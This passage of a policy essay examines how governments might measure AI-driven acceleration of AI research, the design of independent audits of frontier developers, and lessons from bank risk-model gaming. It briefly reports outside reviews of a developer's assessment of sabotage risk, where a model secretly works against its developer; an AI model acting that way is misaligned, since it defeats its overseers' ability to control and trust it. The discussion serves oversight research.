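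In October, ARI proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). At the time, a federal task force under Jay Clayton was working out the government's relationship with developers.

Some developers also want the government to measure automation. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

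The draft SAFE AI Act goes beyond reporting and includes a power to limit the inputs to AI development. The counting rules would matter far more under such a limit. A mistake in a quarterly report might lead an official to ask a misguided question, but a mistake in counting compute against a cap could stop a permitted project or let a prohibited one continue.

### How definitions produce the numbers

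Two developers published figures on automation this autumn. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates its compute. Using ratings by its own models, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision. Google DeepMind reported that about 88 percent of its code changes needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026).

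It is tempting to subtract 88 from 100 and conclude that Anthropic has automated 26 percent of its work and Google 12 percent. A single company could report both figures. Suppose it completes 100 research tasks, each of which is one code change:

| How the company did the task | Tasks |
|---|---|
| AI worked without human help | 12 |
| AI led and a person supervised | 14 |
| A person made the plan and AI wrote the code | 44 |
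| A person did the work | 30 |

AI led 26 of these tasks (12 + 14) and wrote the code for 70, while 88 needed a human (14 + 44 + 30). The 70 would make the most impressive headline. All three figures are accurate, but readers need the full table to compare them.

The real figures are even harder to compare, because Anthropic measured research and development while Google counted code changes. Neither figure measures how important the tasks were. An AI might lead a quarter of a company's projects while people still led the few that determined what the next model could do.

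Lines of code are also a poor measure of research progress. In July, METR (2026) listed reasons why a surge in code at Anthropic might overstate the gain in research. AI-written code may be more than twice as long as human code that does the same thing. AI may also speed people up more than twentyfold on low-stakes code that is worth 5 to 20 percent as much as normal code. If it is worth 10 percent as much, twenty times the amount of code has only twice the value of the original amount of normal code.

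A company could ask its researchers instead, but their answers are also weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a survey of staff provided little information about the level of risk. It cited the small sample, the framing and coarseness of the questions, and earlier research showing that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

Even with an accurate measure of productivity, people would still disagree about its effect on AI progress, which depends on compute as well as staff. A METR researcher guessed that overall progress would double once researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at around 5 times for a closely related measure, and suggests that another group's model implies about 8. Anthropic had estimated that doubling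 would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed, or about 40 times. If a company's staff really were four times as productive, its progress would have more than doubled by the first estimate but fallen far short of doubling by the last. A compute breakdown would not settle the disagreement, but it would help researchers find out which estimate is closest.

### A speed-up just below two

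The dispute directly affects risk reports because Anthropic's framework has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, to cross it, capabilities must be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than extra compute or other inputs. An outsider cannot judge the second condition without knowing how the company's compute has grown and what it was used for.

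METR sent staff into Anthropic from August to October to study the question. On Anthropic's version of a general capability index, scores since October 2025 had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If the rate had exactly doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, so a threshold that counted only AI's contribution would give a different answer from one that counted the whole acceleration.

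The public received METR's conclusion without much of the evidence behind it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. News coverage also simplified the finding. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens by describing development as around twice as fast as a year ago, but METR's conclusion covered only well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

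In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was a speed-up just below 2x and it considered a figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97x.

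"Less than two" and "roughly two" both fairly describe 1.97, but they leave very different impressions when the threshold is two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks they have. Anthropic could have avoided much of the confusion by publishing its estimate and the range around it. Doing so would probably have helped competitors very little.

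### Secrets, rivals and relabelling

Other parts of a breakdown are more useful to competitors. If Developer A learned that Developer B used 60 percent of its compute for AI-designed experiments, it would know that B considered this a good use of scarce chips. Developer A might then copy the strategy, which would speed up the race. Charnock and colleagues raised a similar concern about publishing the capabilities of internal models.

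ARI proposes keeping the reports confidential and requiring public summaries only for safety, evaluation and oversight, where it considers the information less commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could publish industry-wide totals. That protects companies poorly when there are few of them. If Developers A and B were the only two and the government published an average of 35 percent, Developer A could double it, subtract its own 10 percent and learn that Developer B was at 60 percent. With five companies, Developer A could work out only the average of the other four.

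The case for collecting the information is strongest if governments might act on it. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called for the United States to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). An agreement to slow down would be hard to enforce if each company could define automation for itself. Anthropic says it would expect its published figures to shift if developers coordinated on pacing.

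However, a company gains more from changing its labels when more depends on the figure. Developer B could have a researcher suggest a broad topic, let AI design 500 experiments on it, and call all 500 human-designed. If it did this for half of its AI-designed experiments, its reported AI-designed share would fall from 60 to 30 percent without any change in its research. An honest company could make the same choice, because the boundary between human-designed and AI-designed experiments is unclear.

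ARI reduces the incentive by promising that no developer would be penalized merely for a truthful disclosure. Developers would be penalized for knowingly false statements and for failing to keep records, but they could correct honest mistakes. A worrying figure could still lead to stricter reporting duties. Publishing a list of examples that settles whether cases like the 500 experiments count as human-designed would probably make the figures more comparable than reporting them to another decimal place would.

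### What could be verified from outside

Outsiders can estimate a company's total compute. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI used around 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, across research, training and inference. An estimate like this could show that a company had reported only a tenth of its true total, but it couldn't detect an error of a fifth. Chan and colleagues think third parties could also use public sources to estimate headcount and some of the distribution of compute.

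Finding out whether a person or an AI designed an experiment requires a developer's internal records, because nobody can tell from a data centre's electricity use. The software that assigns jobs to chips normally logs which account submitted each one, so a regulator could require AI agents to use separate accounts from staff. Auditors would still have to check what the agents' jobs were for and who had come up with them.

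Auditors could check a sample of jobs instead of every one. Suppose Developer B claimed that 10 percent of its compute went to AI-designed experiments when the true figure was 60 percent. An auditor could draw 20 jobs at random, with each job's chance of selection proportional to its compute. The chance that five or fewer of them were AI-designed would be about 0.16 percent, so the sample would almost certainly show that the claim was false. It would be too small to reliably distinguish 10 percent from 12, and it would miss any jobs that the company had removed from the log.

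Broader questions take much longer to check. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks. Repeating it every quarter at five developers would take 550 person-weeks a year, the work of about twelve people. Assessing each developer once a year would take about three people. Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, want Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, which could easily pay for either. A regulator could therefore collect a few figures each quarter and reserve the full investigation for companies whose figures had changed sharply or were inconsistent.

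## Illinois and Washington: relying on an outside examiner

An outside examiner can read a developer's confidential evidence and report only a conclusion. The public then gets a short report that someone outside the company has checked, and the company keeps most of its secrets. Illinois will require these examinations from 2028, and in Washington the White House and members of Congress are working on their own versions.

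### Illinois: an audit of compliance

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The act closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its most important addition is an audit. Large developers must hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The act also sets rules for auditors' access and for how companies report, keep and publish the results, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

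New York does not require an audit. A developer there must describe how it uses outside assessors and report how far they took part in its assessments, but it can truthfully report that they took no part. Levi and colleagues describe Illinois as going a significant step further than both earlier states, and Davis Wright Tremaine lists the audit among the features Illinois added to the template. New Yorkers may still benefit from the Illinois rule, because most companies large enough to fall under one of these laws will probably fall under all three.

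SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a thorough audit cost $2 million, a company could save money in the first year of the requirement by skipping the audit and paying the maximum fine. Skipping it again the next year could cost $3 million, and the bad publicity might hurt the company more than either the fine or the price of an audit.

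SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, shows what a compliance audit can contain. Its auditors would have assessed a developer's steps to comply, listed any violations, examined the developer's internal controls and signed the report to certify the results. The developer would have published a redacted copy, and the Attorney General could have asked for the full report.

Such an audit can find things that a regulator reading the company's own report would miss. An auditor with access to the company's records might find an alarming test run that the company left out. An auditor who checked whether the promised safeguards were active on every route into a model might have found the contractor platforms that Anthropic forgot.

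How much the auditor finds depends on how many records they check. Suppose a company promises to run five tests before each of its twelve releases in a year, and skips three of those 60 tests. If the auditor checks the records for ten of the 60, chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one skipped test is 43 percent. Checking 30 raises it to 88 percent. A law that requires an annual audit without specifying how thorough it must be could result in either the ten-record audit or the 30-record one.

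### Compliant does not mean safe

An auditor can confirm that a company kept its promises without establishing that its model is safe. In the running example, the developer ran the laboratory test it had promised, and the model scored 38, below the threshold of 50. Given the same facts, an examiner asked whether the developer kept its promises could reach a quite different conclusion from one asked whether the model is safe.

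| Question for the examiner | Possible conclusion |
|---|---|
| Did the developer follow its plan? | Yes. It ran the promised test and applied its own threshold. |
| Is the plan good enough? | No. It allows the developer to test with the safeguards on and count refusals as wrong answers. |
| Is this model safe to release? | Doubtful. It got 54 percent of the questions it attempted right, and someone may get past the safeguards. |

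An Illinois auditor answers the question in the first row by checking whether the developer complied with the law and with a framework that the developer wrote. A clean result therefore offers little reassurance if the framework is weak.

Auditors might improve frameworks indirectly. An auditor who has to certify a vague promise of "appropriate testing" risks having approved testing that later turns out to have been poor, so they have a reason to ask for more precise wording. But the company can look for an auditor who doesn't ask for it.

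Compliance audits also have advantages over more ambitious reviews. Whether a company ran a promised test has a definite answer, and two competent auditors should usually agree on it. There is no settled method for deciding whether a frontier model is safe, and as Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A state that required auditors to judge safety might get confident conclusions based on little evidence.

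### The White House: a classified benchmark and a hiring deadline

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary arrangements. In Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, President Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. He also told them to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to models up to 30 days before public release, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026).

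In this design the government is the examiner, and outsiders may never learn the result. There are good reasons to keep hacking tests secret, since a published benchmark would show attackers which skills the government worries about, and developers could train their models to do well on it. But if a company rated its model's hacking ability as moderate in a system card and the classified test indicated that it was higher, readers of the card would have no way of knowing. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so it would provide no evidence about biological weapons.

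Thirty days is a short time for testing. An earlier version of the order had a 90-day review, and industry leaders reportedly wanted 14 days, according to The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order*. Thirty calendar days include about 21 working days, barely more than the 20 that the EU's Code of Practice suggests as a minimum for most evaluations, while 14 calendar days include only ten. The government could also get less than 30 days, because the order allows access "up to" 30 days ahead.

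The order gave no role to CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that already tests AI models. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that CAISI had recently announced new testing agreements but had to take the announcement down while the White House worked on the order.

In late September, after the summer's break-ins, the White House announced another executive order and an accord with AI companies. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them. The Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a federal task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, now oversees the accord. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the SI Force adopted its charter in October.

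The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when its six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By the same date, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

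The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are any standards to audit against, and those standards will be the companies' own. The published list contains no deadline for completing an audit and no mention of publishing the audit. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with a firm that had never tested an AI model.

The deadline could still be useful. An auditor who arrives early can tell a company that a planned control is too vague to check, which is easier to fix before the company adopts it. The six companies will also have experience with outside audits a year before Illinois requires them. But the accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, so a company that disliked its auditor's questions could end the arrangement.

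Two weeks before the accord, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media had asked the Senate for more, namely compulsory independent audits and safety standards set by the government. In its letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) also signed, the coalition wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Without outside standards, an audit mainly tests whether a company follows its own policies.

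### Three bills in Congress

Three federal bills would make outside examination compulsory. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audit requirement could remain in force under any of them.

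| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Outside verification, without binding federal safety standards | A licence before release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or public use |
| Role of officials | Oversee the system and block dangerous models | Approve or refuse each release | Test models directly and block dangerous ones |

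The bills differ most in how directly officials can examine the evidence. Under the SAFE AI Act, a government evaluator could look at the 30 refusals in the example and ask the developer to run the test again without safeguards. Under the other two, officials would normally depend on a private verifier to notice the refusals and report them. That dependence matters more under the MONITOR Act, because officials would have to approve or refuse a release based partly on the verifier's interpretation.

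The FRONTIER Act has changed several times. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July as the core of a much longer draft. Trahan published a summary of an updated version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally joined the new bill.

The July version would require a developer to publish a transparency report for each new model, with redactions for trade secrets and security, and to report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. Large developers would also report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The largest of these would also need a licensed verifier. The maximum penalty was $1 million per violation per day, so a month-long violation could cost $30 million,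 compared with $1 million in California.

Verifiers under that version would have answered a harder question than an Illinois auditor. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, explains in a defence of the bill that they would have assessed whether a developer's framework, if followed properly, would adequately reduce catastrophic risk. In the example, this assessment is what would expose the plan to test with safeguards on.

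The July bill, however, left the definition of "adequate" to the new Under Secretary, who would also write the rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest, their funding and the minimum contents of an assessment. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* objects that a single line in the bill's definitions creates this post. Leaving these decisions to an official is sensible for a technology that changes quickly, but Congress could pass the bill without anyone knowing how rigorous the examinations would be.

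The SAFE AI Act would give officials the most direct view, and it is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest bill, partly because it would also let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow. They see its slow start as its biggest problem. The power to halt a model in an emergency would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the embedded evaluators might not start until mid-2028, several months after the first Illinois audits could begin.

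### What outside examiners have found so far

The research group METR has done some of the most detailed outside reviews, all with the companies' consent. In 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage, in which a model secretly works against its developer. Anthropic had judged this risk very low but not completely negligible. METR agreed, although it had doubts about some of Anthropic's arguments and evidence.

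METR's view of Anthropic's February 2026 section on automated research was similarly mixed. In both cases, a one-line statement that "METR agrees the risk is low" would have been true but omitted the criticism. The criticism matters because a company that reaches the right verdict through poor reasoning may misjudge the next model, and it can fix its reasoning only if somebody points out the fault.

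METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covers four developers. An examiner who reviews several companies together can ask them all the same questions and notice when one company's answer is unusually weak, a comparison that no single company's report can offer. The examiner can also report that a weakness is common across the industry without revealing exactly how any one developer's defences work.

Redactions limit how well readers can check such reviews. METR told readers of its autumn study of Anthropic that the company had removed most of the best evidence. Readers could not learn this from a blacked-out paragraph in a company's own report. METR's readers know that an outsider has seen the missing evidence and considers it important, but they still have to trust METR's reading of it.

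Voluntary access also lets the developer decide whether an examiner gets in. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight. METR does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which removes one source of pressure, but it can't do them if the companies stop giving it access. An examiner in that position has to consider how a harsh report would affect its next request for access.

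### How hard the examiner looked

The statement "an independent examiner found the risk to be low" could be based on three days of reading or six months of testing. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) try to make this difference clear. They define an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. By this definition, checking whether a company followed its own plan is only part of an audit.

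There are four proposed AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At AAL-1, an examiner reviews particular systems for a limited time. At AAL-4, verification is continuous and should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the examiner. The levels describe how much confidence an audit justifies, so an audit at any level could reach a good or bad verdict on a model.

In a brief audit of the laboratory test, the examiner might use records supplied by the developer to confirm that the model scored 38 and refused 30 questions. In an audit meant to withstand deception, the examiner would also have to establish that those records were complete. For example, the examiner might compare the list of tests with the logs of the chips that ran them to look for runs the developer had left out.

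How much a reader can learn from a clean verdict depends on the level of the audit. Suppose one frontier model in ten is dangerous, and auditors never raise false alarms. If a quick audit catches 30 percent of dangerous models, then 7.2 percent of the models that pass are still dangerous, so a pass is weak evidence of safety. If a thorough audit catches 90 percent, the figure is 1.1 percent. Both auditors would report the same verdict, and a reader who saw only that verdict could not tell a small reduction in risk from a ninefold one.

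Printing the level beside the verdict would fix much of this while revealing almost no confidential information. Someone would have to check that the label is accurate, though, because a company could otherwise pay for a quick audit and advertise it as a thorough one.

### Who chooses and pays the examiner

King argues for private verifiers who compete on reputation and price and lose their licences if their work is biased or shoddy. Competition could bring in specialists whom the government can't afford to employ, and a verifier with several clients would learn which methods work. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece on an earlier draft of the bill, gives another reason not to leave the testing to CAISI: the necessary tests do not exist yet. Several firms trying different approaches may invent better tests than a single agency would.

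But the auditor's customer is the company being examined, which may prefer a lenient auditor to a good one. Suppose three auditors each have an independent 70 percent chance of finding a serious fault. A company that must accept whichever one a regulator assigns has a 30 percent chance of a clean report. If it can find out what all three would report and hire the most favourable, its chance rises to 66 percent. This is a form of selective reporting in which the company selects the auditor instead of the test.

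There is good evidence that payment rules matter, although it comes from factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to wrongly report a reading as within the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

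The comparison with AI is imperfect because measuring a chimney again gives a definite number, while a second team of AI auditors might honestly disagree with the first. That makes repeat checks less conclusive. It probably also makes payment more important, because auditors can more easily defend a lenient judgment.

The small number of clients adds to the pressure. There are roughly five frontier developers, so an auditor that served them all equally would lose a fifth of its income if one left. If the regulator pooled the developers' fees and paid auditors from the pool, auditors would depend less on each client, and the government would not have to run any tests. New York already charges large developers for the running costs of its new office, so such a levy would not be entirely new.

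The government could also do the examining itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a blueprint that assumes a new market of private assessors, and suggests that with so few developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. It also warns that CAISI's capacity would limit the force of any testing requirement, because the agency would have to keep up with every frontier release. Government examiners might not be fully independent either, since an administration that wants American companies to win a race with China might not welcome a finding that delays one of them.

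### How much of the examiner's report to publish

Even a fully independent examiner has to decide how much to tell the public. A standard rating like the one *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests is easy to compare, and a company is more likely to open its files if little of their contents will be published. A detailed report lets other experts check the examiner, who can also be wrong. But it takes longer to clear for publication, and a dispute over redactions could delay it until the company has replaced the model.

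The choice matters less where a regulator can read the full version, because officials can check the examiner on the public's behalf, as California's Attorney General could have done under SB 1047. If people outside the company receive only the rating, they can't tell a careful examiner from a careless one until something goes wrong.

A short public report can still include the facts that readers need to judge the examination:

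- which question the examiner answered, and against whose standards
- how many people worked on it, and for how long
- who chose and paid them
- what access they asked for, and what the company refused
- where they disagreed with the company, even if they accepted its overall verdict

The list would fit on a page, and almost nothing in it would help a rival developer or someone planning an attack. It would embarrass a company that had refused access, so it works better when the audit is compulsory. Under a voluntary arrangement, the company can invite a less demanding examiner next time.

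## Banks: from one risk number to loan-by-loan data

For about thirty years, bank supervisors have used risk figures that banks calculate themselves. They began with a single number for each bank's trading risk, and in the United States they now also collect data on individual loans. Economists have compared the banks' figures with later outcomes, so the evidence on gaming is much better for banking than for AI.

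Banks also have a stronger reason to game their figures than AI developers do under current laws. A bank must fund part of its business with capital, mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors. Riskier assets require more capital, and banks generally consider capital expensive, so a bank saves money by reporting less risk. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets the international standards, which its members put into their national rules.

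### Two portfolios with the same value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) is an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. At the 99 percent level, the bank should lose more than its VaR on only 1 percent of trading days. The figure gives no indication of how much more. Two invented portfolios show why this matters:

| Result over 1,000 trading days | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
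| 975 ordinary days | Gains, or losses under $10 million | Gains, or losses under $10 million |
| 15 bad days | Loses $10 million each day | Loses $10 million each day |
| 10 worst days | Loses $12 million each day | Loses $200 million each day |
| 99 percent VaR | $10 million | $10 million |

On its ten worst days, portfolio A loses $120 million in total and portfolio B loses $2 billion. Portfolios like B are fairly common, because a trader who insures other investors against rare events collects steady income until one happens. If the bank limits the trader's VaR but pays a bonus on profits, the trader has a good reason to choose B.

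The Basel Committee has since replaced VaR with expected shortfall in its capital rules for trading. Expected shortfall is the average loss on the worst 2.5 percent of days, which is $10.8 million for portfolio A and $86 million for portfolio B. It is still a single number, but a reader can learn much more from it than from VaR, so choosing a better summary can sometimes help as much as asking for a longer report.

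### Checking the number against daily losses

In the late 1990s, supervisors began to let banks use their own models to calculate the capital they needed against trading losses. American banks' trading portfolios came to about $2 trillion in 2017, or a tenth of their total assets, according to *Banks Next Top Model* (2022).

Under the original formula, a bank scaled its one-day VaR up to ten days, typically by multiplying it by √10, and then multiplied the result by at least three. For a one-day VaR of $10 million, the capital requirement was:

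$10 million × √10 × 3 ≈ $95 million

Supervisors backtest the model by counting exceptions, the days when the bank lost more than the VaR it had reported. A bank with up to four exceptions in a year is in the green zone and keeps the multiplier of three. Five to nine exceptions put it in the yellow zone, where the multiplier rises. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the multiplier becomes four, which would raise the requirement in the example to $126 million.

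Backtesting is a strong check because the bank commits to a figure before it knows the result, and it gets a new result about 250 times a year. But backtesting counts exceptions regardless of their size, so portfolios A and B would pass equally often.

Backtesting is also slow to catch small understatements. If daily results are independent and normally distributed, a bank that reports its VaR 12 percent too low will have exceptions on about 2 percent of days instead of 1 percent, but it still has a 44 percent chance of staying in the green zone for a year. A bank that reports its VaR accurately has an 11 percent chance of leaving the green zone in that time.

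### The London Whale

In January 2012, traders in JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested the bank's spare deposits, took so much risk that they pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit. They traded credit derivatives, contracts that work like insurance against companies failing to pay their debts. The press later nicknamed the trader behind the largest deals the London Whale. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reconstructs the case from nearly 90,000 documents, along with recorded phone calls and interviews.

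The CIO's VaR limit was $95 million, and the limit for the whole bank was $125 million. The bank used a 95 percent VaR, meaning it expected losses to exceed the VaR about one day in twenty. After four days over the limit, chief executive Jamie Dimon and the chief risk officer approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit to $140 million. A week later the bank approved a new model for the CIO. On the same positions, the new model gave a VaR of $66 million, compared with $132 million under the old one.

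Staff had recommended lowering the CIO's limit to $70 million at the same time, but the bank left it at $95 million, which gave the traders room to take much more risk. By the end of March they had increased the face value of the portfolio from $51 billion to $157 billion.

| Date | VaR under the new model | VaR under the old model |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2012 | $66 million | $132 million |
| 6 April 2012 | $68 million | $192 million |

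Anyone who saw only the new figures would have thought that risk had risen by 3 percent, when under the old model it had risen by 45 percent.

The CIO had a reasonable argument for changing the model. According to the analyst who designed the new one, the bank's losses had not exceeded its VaR on any day in the previous year. If a 95 percent VaR is accurate and the days are independent, the chance of a year without such a loss is about three in a million, so the old model was almost certainly too cautious for the markets of that year.

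But the people who wanted a lower figure also controlled the new model. The analyst who designed it worked with the traders, had never designed a VaR model before and felt rushed by his supervisor. He typed data into spreadsheets by hand each day. The bank later found a calculation error that had probably halved the model's estimate of volatility, and went back to the old model in May. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012.

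Another measure, which estimated how much the portfolio could lose over a year of severe market stress, gave the bank a better warning. For late February the estimate was $6.3 billion, and one of the CIO's risk managers called the results "garbage". The estimate came close to the eventual loss partly by luck, since the traders made large purchases afterwards, but it was at least on the right scale. The CIO's analyst also proposed dividing positions between two sets of books to get the lowest capital requirement, calling the split "a matter of labeling". An AI developer could do much the same by relabelling AI-designed experiments as human-designed.

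More detailed reporting would not have been enough to prevent the losses. The bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), received routine reports of the broken limits and notice of the new model. The subcommittee found no evidence that the OCC had analysed the breaches or asked about the trading behind them. The bank began leaving important CIO data out of its reports in February and March, but the OCC didn't notice until newspapers exposed the trades in April.

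CIO traders broke risk limits and advisories more than 330 times in four months, so an official reading every notice might well have stopped paying attention. The subcommittee recommended that regulators investigate breaches and any new risk model that substantially lowers a bank's reported risk. A regulator could apply the recommendation about new risk models to AI by requiring developers who change a test or threshold to report results under both the old and new methods.

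### How often banks understate their risk

Banks also understate risk in less extreme ways than in the London Whale case. In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) collected the VaR figures and exceptions of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Europe and Canada from 2002 to 2013. This gave them 497 observations, each covering one bank in one quarter.

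A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR but not have more exceptions. A rise in exceptions therefore means the bank's estimates have become too low. Begley and colleagues found that when a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. They compared each bank with its own record and controlled for shocks that affected all banks at once, so the result doesn't simply reflect a few careless banks or the financial crisis.

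A single cause could still have both reduced a bank's capital and made its model fail. To test this, Begley and colleagues compared banks just below and just above the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A bank that has already entered the yellow zone has less to lose from further exceptions. Banks just above the boundary had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. Some banks above it may have had slightly worse models, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

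An accurate model should produce 0.63 exceptions per quarter. Banks averaged only 0.09 from 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, so their figures were too cautious in calm years and much too low during the crisis, when regulators most needed them. These errors roughly cancelled out in the overall average, which was close to 0.63 and made the models look good.

Loans are harder to check than trades because a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower will repay. From 2007, German banks could apply to use their own models to set the capital they held against loans. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) covers 1,603 German banks, 45 of which applied. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under the standard rules.

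This created something close to an experiment. A firm might borrow from two banks, and only one of the loans might be in a portfolio where the bank's own model set the capital requirement. Both banks had to estimate the chance that the firm would default within a year. Their estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower for loans where a lower estimate reduced the capital the bank had to hold.

The banks charged higher interest on the loans they assessed with their own models, which suggests that they knew these loans were risky. Behn and colleagues estimate that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 percent, if the requirements had been based on actual default rates. Banks that were short of capital also tended to make lower risk estimates, and the link between capital and actual losses was weakest where banks had the most discretion over their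 models.

The study found a larger error in banks' estimates for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. It did not find that banks simply cut their estimates on existing loans when the new rules took effect. Behn and colleagues compare this pattern to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. This can happen without anyone writing a false number. It could also happen at an AI developer whose test scores decide whether it can release a model, and a ban like California's on false statements would do little to prevent it.

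### Asking several banks about the same loan

If several banks have rated the same borrower, a supervisor can detect an unusually low risk estimate without waiting for a default. Large companies often borrow from a group of banks that share one loan. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compares the estimates that 15 banks gave American regulators for such loans between 2010 and 2013.

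Estimates of the chance of default could differ by as much as one percentage point between a bank with little capital and one with plenty. For a typical loan, this could change the capital requirement by about a third. The pattern remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, which suggests that it wasn't simply due to optimistic banks choosing to hold less capital. It was also stronger for loans to private companies, where banks can use more of their own judgment.

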